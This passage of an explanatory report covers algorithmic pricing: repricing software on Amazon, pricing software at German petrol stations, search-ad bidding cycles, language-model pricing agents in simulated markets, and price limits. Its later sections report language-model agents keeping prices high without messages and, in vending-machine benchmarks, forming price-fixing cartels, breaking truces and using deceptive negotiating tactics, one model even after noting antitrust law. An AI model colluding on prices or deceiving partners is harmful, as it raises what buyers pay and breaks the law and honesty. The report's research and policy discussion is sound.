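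Chen and colleagues also report that the lowest price and the Buy Box were more volatile for products with flagged sellers. This is weak evidence that software makes prices volatile, because sellers may buy software for products whose prices already move a lot, and the test selects sellers that change their prices often.

### Undercutting and resetting

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* measures how repricing software affects prices, using the dates when customers of a company that sells it switched it on. In an event study, Musolff followed 27,314 offers, each one seller's listing of one product, before and after activation. The study controls for lasting differences between offers and for price changes that affected all offers on the same date.

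Sellers that started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. The sellers' prices fell about 7% on the first day, before the Buy Box price had moved, so they were not just following a falling market. The Buy Box price was down 1.4% after five days and 4.5% after fifteen. The sellers' offers were in the Buy Box 26% of the time before activation, and this share was 11 percentage points higher fifteen days afterwards.

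Sellers choose when to activate the software, and some may activate it because they expect tougher competition. Their prices had been flat for the previous two weeks, so that expectation is unlikely to explain the sudden first cut, but it could explain part of the slower decline over the next two months. The effect on profit is unclear. Among 4,035 offers with sales and cost data, prices fell less, while sales and profits declined, but Musolff warns that sellers who report their costs to the software company are unusual.

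Software companies offer "resetting", which regularly raises a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow. This is meant to keep undercutting from driving prices down to a seller's minimum. Musolff examined leading repricing tools and found that all offered undercutting and most offered some form of resetting. Typically, the seller chooses how far to undercut and what to do when the rival's price falls below the seller's minimum. If the seller selects "use max price", the program raises the price to the seller's maximum. Other tools reset at scheduled times. One company's "Yo-Yo" rule can raise the price to the maximum for 20 minutes every three hours, and another company's tool resets when the seller's past sales have been lowest, so that few buyers see the high price.

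Resetting works only if rivals raise their prices too. Musolff tested whether they do in another event study, which covered products with fewer than six serious competitors. When a seller activated resetting, its highest daily price immediately rose by about 13%. Its rivals' highest prices did not change that day, but were about 3% higher after 60 days and 8% higher after 90. Rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

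The rise is strong evidence that resetting can raise prices across a market, but the delay is puzzling, because an undercutting program should follow a reset within minutes. Perhaps some rivals set their prices by hand, or only later changed the limits in their software. When Musolff included markets with more sellers, the effect on rivals was weaker and less clear, perhaps partly because two undercutters keep following each other's low prices even when a third seller resets.

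### A cycle that one seller controls

These price movements look like Edgeworth cycles, but in Maskin and Tirole's version, sellers randomly decide whether to wait or raise their prices when prices reach the bottom of the cycle. Repricing menus have no option for acting at random. Musolff therefore models sellers who choose a program's settings and then let it run, and this model fits the data better.

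Suppose two sellers with no costs offer the same product and take turns changing their prices. Each round, buyers purchase 12 − p units from the cheaper seller, where p is that seller's price in dollars. A monopolist would charge $6 and earn $36 a round. One seller always undercuts the other by $1. The other does the same, but raises its price to $10 whenever undercutting would take it below $4.

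With a starting price of $10, buyers first pay $9, and the price they pay then falls to $3 in steps of $1. It stays at $3 for another round while the resetting seller resets, and then the undercutter follows that seller up to $9. The average price on the way down is $6, the monopoly price. The resetting seller earns $12.50 a round and the undercutter about $18.88, so together they make 87% of the monopoly profit. No other settings would earn the resetting seller more, as long as the undercutter's minimum is $2 or less.

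In Musolff's model, the average price while prices are falling equals the monopoly price if a monopolist would lose equally by charging too much or too little. The seller that resets the price chooses the cycle's highest and lowest prices. It loses a round of sales each time it resets. A longer cycle makes resets less frequent but also takes prices further from the most profitable level.

The cycle depends on the undercutter's program being able only to undercut, so that it follows its rival's price back up. If the undercutter could hold its price at $4, the resetting seller would jump to $10 and stay there, and the undercutter would earn $32 every round. A resetting program can hold a fixed price if its minimum and maximum are the same, so two resetting sellers can each exploit the other's cycle. Musolff proves that they end up pricing at cost, as two undercutters do, so high prices require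 one seller of each kind.

For the long run, Musolff imagines sellers who meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever kind of program currently pays best. If a share γ of them use undercutting and the rest use resetting, the average price is

cost + 2γ(1 − γ) × (monopoly price − cost).

The factor 2γ(1 − γ) is the share of pairs with one seller of each kind. It cannot exceed one half, so the average price can rise at most halfway from cost to the monopoly price. Prices may dip below their original level during the transition, because many sellers adopt undercutting before resetting becomes common. The price cuts in the first event study could therefore come before an increase.

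This prediction assumes that the available software stays the same, even though undercutters would gain from a better program. Cycles were also still rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. Musolff's strict definition required at least seven consecutive price cuts between peaks and at least four consecutive cycles. When one seller met this definition, a second seller of the same product met it only 35% of the time. Since a cycle takes two sellers, the definition must have missed some cycles or counted other price movements as cycles.

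### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations compete mostly with their neighbours, so researchers can compare small local markets that differ in how many stations use pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compares such markets in Germany, where stations' prices are public and the software became widely available in 2017. a2i Systems developed one widely adopted program (Harrington, 2024).

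No public record shows when a station adopted software, so the researchers inferred it from the station's behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, describe the method in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team looked for abrupt changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week that looked most like a break. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they classified the station as an adopter.

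About 20% of stations met this condition. Every series has some week that looks most like a break, so a few pairs must fall close together by chance. But most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading, which makes the classification more credible.

Stations that adopt software may also differ from others in ways that affect their profits. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to stand in for a decision by its headquarters, which might have subsidised the software. They then estimated how much adoption raised margins when it followed from that decision. This method works only if the decision affects margins through the software alone. If a brand introduced a new loyalty scheme at the same time, for example, the result would be distorted.

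Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In small markets where every station had adopted, they estimated that margins were almost 40% higher than in similar markets where none had. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about 3 cents to the price.

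Better demand prediction alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it should also benefit stations without competitors. In markets where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with one of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishments that Calvano and colleagues found in simulation, but it could also come from a simple rule to match lower prices. The researchers could not see which program a station used, or whether neighbouring stations used the same one. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software.

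### Sawtooth bids in search advertising

Software also bids for advertising space. In the early auctions for places next to search results, the highest bidder got the top place, the next-highest got the one below, and each paid its own bid for each click. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, studied a year of bids at Overture, which ran such auctions. Bids often climbed in small steps and then suddenly dropped, in a sawtooth pattern.

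The rules make this almost inevitable. Suppose the top place brings 200 clicks a day and the second 100. Advertisers A and B each value a click at $5, while C never bids more than $1. If A bids $1.02, B can take the top place for $1.03, and A can take it back for $1.04. This continues until one of them bids $3.00. The other would then earn $398 a day (200 × $1.99) by bidding $3.01, but $399 (100 × $3.99) by dropping to $1.01 and accepting second place, so it drops. The top advertiser can now keep its place for only $1.02, so it lowers its bid too, and the two start outbidding each other again.

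This is an inverted Edgeworth cycle. Better software doesn't stop it, because each bid in the example is a best response to the other bidder's last bid, and no pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium. Faster software only makes each cycle take less time.

In 2002, Google began running its search auctions under a different rule, the generalised second-price auction, and Overture later switched to it. Each advertiser pays the next-highest bid instead of its own. If A bids $4, B bids $2 and C bids $1, A pays $2 a click for the top place and B pays $1 for the second. A can't save money by lowering its bid slightly, and B would have to pay $4 a click to move up, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

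The new rule made it possible for bids to settle, but Edelman and Ostrovsky found that advertisers kept bidding strategically on both companies' search engines. In the example, B could raise its bid to $3 without paying any more, which would make A pay an extra $200 a day. An advertiser that wants to beat its rival, and not just earn money, would do this.

Many advertisers now give an automatic bidder a target, such as $4 of sales for every dollar spent, and let it adjust all their bids to meet that target. These programs can push each other's bids up and down even in second-price auctions. Suppose advertiser A's bid sets the price that B pays for one search term, B's sets the price that C pays for another, and C's sets the price that A pays for a third. If A raises its bids, B's return falls, so B's program lowers its bids. C then pays less, so its program raises its bids, and A's program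 lowers its bids in response.

A's original increase has come back as a decrease, so the loop gain is negative. If each program changes its bids by 80 cents for every dollar its costs change, the loop gain is −0.8³, or about −0.51, and bids settle. If each changes them by $1.10, the loop gain is about −1.33, and the swings grow until something limits them. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) analysed larger networks of such programs and found that bids could cycle, move in patterns that nearly but never exactly repeat, or settle at levels that depend on where they started. These findings come from theory and simulation, so they don't show how often advertisers' bids behave this way.

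### Setting prices and advertising bids together

Sellers on Amazon often set prices and bid for sponsored places in the search results at the same time. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) argue that learning algorithms may then coordinate on prices below the competitive level.

The argument depends on advertising costs raising prices. Sellers as a group would do best if none of them paid for the sponsored place and it were assigned at random, but competition makes them bid for it. If a click costs 20 cents and one click in two leads to a sale, advertising adds 40 cents to the cost of each sale made through the ad, and sellers pass part of this on to buyers. Algorithms that learn to bid less have lower costs and may charge less, even as they learn not to undercut each other.

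Zhao and Berman simulated pairs of Q-learners that chose among 15 prices and 10 bids. They varied the share of shoppers who look only at the sponsored product. With no such shoppers, the learners charged 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47, as in earlier research. When the share was high, the learners bid much less than competing sellers would, and their prices fell below the competitive level. Zhao and Berman also proved that beyond some share of such shoppers, even two sellers that colluded perfectly on prices and bids would charge less than competing sellers.

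"Competitive" here refers to sellers who also compete for advertising. The competitive price would be even lower without advertising, so buyers benefit partly from the removal of a cost that the advertising auction created. Amazon would lose advertising revenue but earn more commission from higher sales. Raising the minimum bid would not help Amazon much, because in the simulations this pushed the learners further towards low bids. Raising the commission worked better.

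The researchers looked for signs of this effect in a year of Amazon data on 2,382 search terms, collected from April 2024. They estimated how far down the page shoppers look and how many sellers use algorithms. Search terms with more algorithmic sellers had higher prices where shoppers look at many products and lower prices where shoppers look at only a few.

This is the predicted pattern, but Zhao and Berman call their analysis correlational. Sellers' bids are private, so they couldn't check directly whether the algorithms bid less. Their estimate of algorithm use is also rough. They count a seller as algorithmic if its price has a correlation of at least 0.3 with the average price for the search term, but a shared rise in costs or a holiday sale could also produce that correlation. By this measure, 31% of sellers used algorithms, compared with the 2.4% that Chen and colleagues flagged about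 ten years earlier. Automated pricing has probably spread since then, but much of the difference must come from the looser test. Zhao and Berman report similar results with other cut-offs.

### Prices that reveal too little

Stable prices are especially hard to interpret because, unlike price cycles, they don't show whether sellers are reacting to each other. Musolff points out that two sellers whose programs match each other's prices may quickly reach the monopoly price and stay there. Without knowing the sellers' costs, an observer couldn't tell those prices from steady competitive ones.

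Researchers also cannot observe the same market without the software. Musolff's event studies compare offers with their own past, and Assad and colleagues compare stations with other stations. But once one seller automates, its competitors' prices change too, even if those competitors never buy any software. The studies can therefore estimate the effect of one more adopter more reliably than the effect of automation on the whole market.

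These methods can easily miss runaway prices. The two booksellers whose rules drove a textbook to $23 million changed their prices about once a day, so in the ten days before the peak neither would have reached the 20 changes that Chen and colleagues required. The out-of-print book would not have been among the best-sellers they studied either. Musolff's definition of a price war covers only falling prices, with steps of at most $5.

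A seller that notices an absurd price can also correct it within minutes and has no reason to tell anyone. Stock exchanges record every order, so investigators could reconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010, but shoppers and researchers see an online marketplace's prices only when they happen to look. If a maximum price in the software stops a spiral early, an outsider sees only an expensive product. The small number of known price spirals is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

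## What do language-model agents do when they compete?

Some companies now use language models to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative-AI pricing tools. These systems are too new to have produced much public data, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), so researchers mostly study them in simulated markets.

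Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with random prices, a language model is already trained on a large amount of text and can set a plausible price in the first round. But small changes to its instructions or data can change how it reacts to rivals.

### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues put pairs of language-model agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The agents used GPT-4, in experiments from late 2023 and early 2024. In each round, an agent received a written goal, its unit cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It then output new notes and a price. The prompt did not mention collusion or that the rival was a computer program.

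The experiment compared two prompts that both asked for maximum long-run profit and differed in only a few lines. One warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Each prompt was tested in 21 runs of 300 rounds, whereas Calvano's Q-learners had needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Agents with the profit-protecting prompt charged more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their profits were close to the monopoly level.

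High prices also appeared when demand was random and when one product was better than the other. In 12 further runs with a prompt stating that early profit is preferable to later profit, which should make undercutting more attractive, the average price was still 1.69. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, averaged 1.79 in 21 runs with the profit-protecting prompt. When agents with different prompts met, the one with the profit-protecting prompt charged more and its rival earned more.

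Language-model agents can also avoid competing by dividing up products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that they did this in quantity competition with several goods. To see why they might, suppose Cournot's two spring owners each sell still and sparkling water, and the price of each kind in dollars is 12 minus the total litres sold. If they compete in both, each earns $16 on each kind, or $32. If they split the kinds between them, each sells 6 litres and earns $36. Either could gain $9 by also selling 3 litres of the other's kind, so the division isn't an equilibrium of the one-round game.

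### Do the agents fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

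Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, so the opposite results are good evidence that the sentence's content mattered. But the effects are small and don't show that fear of price wars explains most of the high prices.

The researchers estimated that, with the profit-protecting prompt, an agent's price moved by about 10 cents for every dollar its rival's price had moved in the previous round, and by 48 cents for every dollar its own had moved. A deviation that both agents share shrinks to about 59% of its size each round, so by the eigenvalue test these prices are stable against small disturbances.

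Fish and colleagues consider the agents' reaction to their rival's price consistent with rewards and punishments, but it could also be ordinary competition. In this market, a seller that best-responded in every round would cut its price by about 40 cents for each dollar its rival cut, which is more than the agents did.

A seller can't rule out high prices by asking the model about them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

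### How long standard learners take

Other software might keep prices just as high, so Bichler and colleagues first let seven standard learning algorithms compete with each other. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 10 cents each. Buyers take 1,000 units a round from the cheaper seller, or 500 from each if the prices are equal, and pay at most 36 cents per unit. Sellers choose from 21 prices spaced 1.3 cents apart, so undercutting should stop at 12.6 cents (two steps above cost) or below.

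Three of the learners (Exp3, BM-RM and UCB) are bandit learners, which learn only from the profit they earned at the price they charged. PPO is a reinforcement learner that adjusts its pricing to raise its total profit over time. The other three are full-information learners, which use the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. One of these, weighted fictitious play, sets the price that would have earned the most against the rival's recent prices.

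The researchers ran each of the 28 pairings, including each learner against a copy of itself, ten times, with ten million rounds per run. In 25 pairings, the price ended in the competitive region. The table shows how long it took to get there.

| Pairing | Rounds until the price stayed in the competitive region |
|---|---|
| Two full-information learners | Up to 10,000 |
| One full-information learner | 50,000 (median) |
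| No full-information learner | 640,000 (median) |
| Two copies of BM-RM | About 4 million |

Most of these learners eventually reach the competitive price, but 640,000 rounds would take 73 years at one price change an hour, so buyers might never pay it.

The three exceptions were UCB against UCB at 34.3 cents, PPO against weighted fictitious play at 21.9 cents, and UCB against PPO at 16.6 cents. The two copies of UCB did not learn to undercut each other. PPO is designed to maximise long-run profit but still ended in the competitive region in five of its seven pairings, so a long-run goal is not enough to produce high prices.

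### Profiting from slow learners

Calling a language model in every round is expensive, so Bichler and colleagues designed an agent that calls one only every 25 rounds. At each call, Gemini 3 Flash received a table of its sales and earnings at each price over the last 75 rounds. It was not given the rival's price. It returned a probability for each of the 21 possible prices, and a program drew the next 25 prices from those probabilities.

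This summary agent played ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each of Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB. It earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting. In the last 200 rounds, it charged the lower price 57% to 60% of the time and the higher price 28% to 38% of the time.

Its opponents were still far from settling after 2,000 rounds. Their settings also made them easy to undercut, because Exp3 picked a price at random in 30% of rounds and BM-RM in 50%, and these rates never fell. The researchers chose the settings by testing each learner against copies of itself, without trying to help the language model. But a seller that replaced such a learner with one that explores less over time might keep much more of the profit.

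A fairly simple formula can reproduce most of the summary agent's behaviour. It gives a bit more than half the weight to the prices it has charged recently and divides the rest among prices that have earned well, with a penalty for prices above its usual price. It also sometimes tries one of the four prices just above its usual price. When the formula replaced the language model in 70 games, its average price late in the game differed from the model's by 2 cents on average, compared with 3.3 to 7.4 cents for the other pricing rules tested.

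The formula also explains why two summary agents end up pricing near cost. When a high price stops producing sales, the agent treats it as a bad price and charges less, without considering that its rival might follow if it raised its price again. Bichler and colleagues proved that the formula is not a no-regret learner, because some sequences of rival prices make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The summary agent may therefore do badly against an opponent that studies it, even though it succeeded against these four learners.

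### Opponents that learn faster

Bichler and colleagues also rebuilt Fish and colleagues' agent, which sees the full record of both sellers' prices and sets a new price every round. They gave it the profit-protecting prompt and tested it against learners and simple rules. Each row of the table reports a single run.

| Opponent of the full-history agent | Rounds | Language model's share of joint profit |
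|---|---|---|
| Charges one step below the model's last price | 86 | 84% |
| Full-information regret matching | 300 | 75% |
| PPO | 230 | 66% |
| Exp3 | 300 | 63% |
| Raises its price after a sale, otherwise lowers it | 100 | 50% |
| Weighted fictitious play | 100 | 46% |
| Coin betting | 300 | 29% |

Coin betting, another full-information learner, kept its price one or two steps below the language model's high prices and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the model stopped setting high prices, and both sellers' prices fell gradually to about 19 cents. Weighted fictitious play also finished ahead of the model, whose share was only about 35% in the last 40 rounds. The model's 75% share against regret matching was a small amount of money, because the two sellers together earned only 16% of the monopoly profit.

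The model did best against the rule that always charged one step less than the model's last price. Every five rounds, the model raised its price to the ceiling, then lowered it each round, staying below the rule's price. With prices numbered from 0 (cost) to 20 (the ceiling), its sequence could have been 20, 18, 16, 14, 12. In those rounds the rule would charge 11, 19, 17, 15 and 13, so the model would have the lower price in four rounds out of five. It would earn 84.5% of the profit, almost exactly its share in the experiment. In Musolff's model of Amazon, the sellers that reset their prices earned less than the undercutters that followed them. The language model earned more than its undercutter because it cut its price two steps at a time, while the rule could cut only one.

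The rule that raised its price after each sale led to a steady high price instead. When two sellers charge the same, both make a sale, so the model could push the rule's price up by matching it. The model and the rule charged the same price from round 3, reached the ceiling in round 21 and stayed there. Undercutting would have brought a mild punishment, because the rule lowers its price by one step after a round without a sale.

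### What the agents can see

Two full-history agents kept prices high even though their goods were identical. Over five runs of 300 rounds, buyers kept only 15% of the surplus, which is the 36 cents they were willing to pay minus the 10-cent cost. With two summary agents, buyers kept 95% over ten runs of 2,000 rounds.

The summary agent's prices were low partly because of how the researchers chose it. They tested ten configurations against copies of themselves and picked this one for low regret, closeness to equilibrium and similar prices between the two sellers. But they also picked a second summary agent for high profits and prices, after excluding the configurations that learned worst. That agent had the profit-protecting prompt and updated every 50 rounds, and its prices also ended near cost.

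To find out which difference between the two designs mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed parts of the full-history agent and ran each version five times in the market with differentiated goods. The original agent scored between 0.92 and 1.01 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

- Limiting it to 21 prices, or having it state probabilities instead of one price, left prices at the monopoly level.
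- Shortening the record to five rounds did not lower prices either.
- Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score.
- Replacing the record with a summary also roughly halved it.
- Making both of these changes lowered it further, and the complete 50-round summary agent scored 0.13.

Hiding the rival's price and summarising the record were therefore the two most important changes, but the results varied too much between runs to show reliably which mattered more.

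The agents' notes also changed. When agents could see the rival's prices and the full record, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how it might react or how to avoid a price war. The share fell to 82% when agents received a summary instead of the full record, 45% when the rival's price was hidden, and 3% to 6% with both changes. Some of the drop was inevitable, since an agent that can't see its rival's prices has less to write about them. Bichler and colleagues also caution that the notes may not reveal the computation behind a price.

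These results limit how far the earlier experiments generalize. Fish and colleagues gave their agents the full record and the rival's prices, the combination that kept prices highest here. The same model could price quite differently if a shop gave it only the shop's own sales report.

### When one seller resets and the other undercuts

Competing sellers will often use different setups. Bichler and colleagues therefore paired the full-history agent with agents that received a summary but, like the full-history agent, made a decision in every round. One kind of summary agent stated probabilities, and the other stated a single price. Each row of the table is one run of 300 rounds, and the prices and profit shares are for the last 100 rounds.

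| Opponent of the full-history agent | Does the opponent see rival prices? | Average price buyers paid | Full-history agent's share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, probabilities | Yes | 35.6 cents | 34% |
| Summary, probabilities | No | About 26 cents | 29% |
| Summary, single price | Yes | 28 cents | 14% |
| Summary, single price | No | 25 cents | 75% |
| Summary, single price (both GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning) | Yes | About 36 cents | 50% |
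| Summary, single price (both GPT-5.6 Terra, medium reasoning) | Yes | 34 cents | 96% |

In the first run, prices were low and volatile for about 45 rounds and then rose to the top. For the last 100 rounds, the full-history agent charged 36 cents every time. Its rival matched that price in two thirds of those rounds and charged one step less in the rest, taking the whole market each time. The full-history agent earned only a third of the profit, but that was about €87 a round, compared with at most €13 if both had charged a competitive price.

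In the second run, the summary agent could not see its rival's price, but it could tell from its own sales that high prices still worked. The full-history agent repeatedly went back to a high price, lost buyers to the summary agent, and briefly cut its price to win them back before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". It resembles the resetting that commercial repricers offer, except that nobody had programmed it. Hiding the rival's price made prices lower and less steady, but they stayed at about twice the competitive level.

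Prices were high in all six runs, but which seller profited varied with the information and the model. These patterns may not be equilibria. A seller in a steady high-price market could often earn more for one round by undercutting its rival, and the researchers did not test whether it would gain in the long run once the rival reacted.

Adding sellers had no clear effect on price. In three-seller markets that mixed full-history and summary agents, the price fell to between 11.2 and 11.8 cents. Three full-history agents averaged 26 cents, repeatedly undercutting each other and resetting their prices, while four full-history agents charged the full 36 cents from round 74 onwards. More sellers would normally lower the price, and the four-seller result comes from a single run, so it could easily be chance.

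Bichler and colleagues cite *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* as evidence that some deployment choices weaken or break coordination on high prices. Their own mixed markets fit that description with three sellers but not with two.

### Price agreements between vending machines

The pricing agents described so far could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a vending-machine contest run by the AI safety company Andon Labs, agents can also email each other, trade and send money. The machines share one location, and the model with the most money at the end wins. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents know their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

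Several models have formed or joined cartels. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel. Three months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena and was the only model to initiate price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

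Agreements between these agents often don't last, because a promise by email does not make undercutting less profitable. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Andon Labs' counts in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

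The counts do not show that Opus 5 was the least reliable partner, because a model that joins more truces has more chances to break one. A model that joins 40 truces and breaks 11 breaks a smaller share of its truces than one that joins a single truce and breaks it. A fair comparison would require knowing how many truces each model joined and how long they lasted.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished the Arena round, in which the models competed, with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times credits Opus 5 with the highest balance, $11,182, but TechFeed makes clear that this was its average over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, a single-agent test on which it did best.

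### How much can a few runs show?

Hundreds of rounds in one run are not independent observations, because each agent carries its notes and past prices forward. Bichler and colleagues counted keywords in 6,016 notes by full-history agents, but the notes came from only 23 sequences, each written by one seller in one run. They therefore averaged within each sequence first, then weighted all sequences equally.

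A single run can show that something is possible, such as two language models holding a price near the ceiling without exchanging a message, but not how often it happens. Even five runs leave much uncertainty, because a setup that kept prices high only 55% of the time would still produce five high-price runs in a row about one time in twenty. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95% for the underlying rate, and that interval applies only to those simulations.

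Short runs can also be misleading. In the game against coin betting, the two sellers together earned 68% of the monopoly profit in rounds 51 to 100 but only 30% in the last 50 of the 300 rounds. A researcher who stopped after 100 rounds would have reported a market with high prices.

Comparisons between setups are more reliable than the price level in any one of them. The gap between Fish and colleagues' two prompts is far too large to plausibly be due to chance, and so is the gap between full-history and summary agents in Bichler and colleagues' five- and ten-run tests. But real sellers also manage stock, offer many products and change prices at different times, and any of these could alter the result.

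The models' behavior also changes quickly. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive negotiating tactics of earlier models, but that these tactics returned in Fable 5. A company that tests its pricing agent would therefore have to retest it after every change of model.

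## Which limits stop a runaway, and what do they cost?

A company can retest its pricing program whenever it changes the underlying model, but nobody tells it when a rival changes theirs. Many sellers, marketplaces and governments therefore put bounds on prices, such as a floor, a ceiling or a limit on how often a price may rise. A bound stops an unstable process from growing but doesn't remove the cause of the instability. A floor or ceiling has no effect until the price reaches it, unlike the pull that regularisation adds to a learning rule.

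### Stuck at the ceiling

Suppose both booksellers had given their programs a maximum price of $200. Starting from $40, bordeebook's price would have risen 27% a day, as it did in reality, and reached the maximum on the seventh day. Profnath would then have charged 0.9983 × $200, or $199.66. Bordeebook's formula would have produced $253.69, the maximum would have cut this to $200, and neither price would have changed again.

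The loop gain at this point is zero, because a price held at its maximum doesn't respond to small changes in the other price. If someone cut bordeebook's price to $190, profnath would follow to $189.68 and bordeebook would return to $200 the same day. The prices are now stable, but their level depends only on the maximum someone entered in the settings.

A price ceiling for either seller would have been enough to stop the runaway. If bordeebook alone had set a $200 maximum, the final prices would have been the same as if both sellers had set one. If profnath alone had set it, profnath would have stopped at $200 and bordeebook at $254.12.

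A bound stops prices like this when they keep moving in one direction. When the loop gain is negative, a bound may only limit how far the price jumps from one side of its rest point to the other. With a loop gain of −1.5 and limits $10 either side of the rest point, the price ends up alternating between the two limits. With only the ceiling, it alternates between $10 above the rest point and $15 below it. The four Cournot firms that switch between producing nothing and producing too much are in the same kind of cycle, with zero output as the bound. Tighter limits make the cycle smaller, but only a change in how the agents react can end it.

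### Whose floor sets the price?

Suppose two sellers each price 1% below the other, starting from $20. One has a floor of $12 and the other a floor of $10. After about 51 moves the price reaches $12. The seller with the higher floor stops there, and the other settles at $11.88. Neither price reaches the $10 floor, so lowering that floor to $5 would change nothing. Raising the $12 floor to $13 would raise both prices by about a dollar.

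The seller whose floor sets the price gains little from it, because buyers looking for the lowest price go to the other seller. That seller would do better with a floor of $9.90, because the other would stop at $10 and could then be undercut. But the other seller can lower its floor too. The owners can end up lowering their floors in turn, in a slower price war that ends at the smallest margin they will accept.

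With more than two sellers, the second-lowest floor sets the price. If the floors are $12, $10 and $8, the first seller drops out at $12 and the other two continue down to $10 and $9.90. So if one seller forgets to set a floor, the damage is limited as long as its rivals have floors.

### When the limit fails too

Sellers who use the same software can lose their protection at the same time. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) describes a failure of RepricerExpress, a repricing tool whose website called it "risk free and safe in every way". Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, its customers' goods went on sale on Amazon's UK site for as little as a penny. One video game retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78.

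RepricerExpress had a fix in place by 8 p.m., according to ChannelX (2014), but by then some sellers had made hundreds of sales. Smith's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) reports that some businesses lost up to $30,000. Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases (Engadget, *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny*, 2014).

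This was a software fault, not a price war, but it shows the weakness of storing a price floor in the repricing program itself, where the same fault can disable both the price calculation and the floor. A separate check can keep working, such as an order system that holds any order priced at less than half of last week's price. Amazon's cancellations were such a check, but they came too late for goods that sellers had already shipped.

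A floor also depends on accurate data. In *Possible Pricing Error*, a thread on Amazon's forum for sellers, one seller blames Amazon for sending false shipping charges to repricing programs. The seller's program subtracted them, and £6 items sold for 67p. An anonymous post can't establish the cause, but the problem it describes is realistic. If a £6 floor applies to the price including shipping, a false shipping charge of £5.33 would let a price of 67p through.

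Amazon's own pricing tool requires sellers to set a minimum price. This protects them from the more expensive mistake, pricing too low, but it would not have stopped the booksellers' prices from rising.

Sellers also have to decide what the program does when it reaches the price floor. It can hold the price there, stop selling or alert a person. The repricing tools that Musolff examined can also raise the price to the seller's maximum, which starts another price war.

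### Reserve prices in auctions

An auctioneer can set a minimum bid, called a reserve price. In the earlier search advertising example, both advertisers valued a click at $5, the top two places brought 200 and 100 clicks a day, and bids cycled between about $1 and $3.

If the reserve price is r, the fight for the top place ends at the bid b for which both places are equally profitable:

200 × (5 − b) = 100 × (5 − r), so b = (5 + r)/2.

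A reserve of $3 makes bids cycle between $3 and $4. The swings are half as large as before, but the advertisers pay more throughout. When bids turn, each advertiser earns $200 a day instead of about $400. The swings disappear only at a reserve of $5, where the advertisers make no profit. Changing the payment rule, as Google did, removes the reason for the cycle and doesn't require the auctioneer to guess what a click is worth.

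### One price change a day in Western Australia

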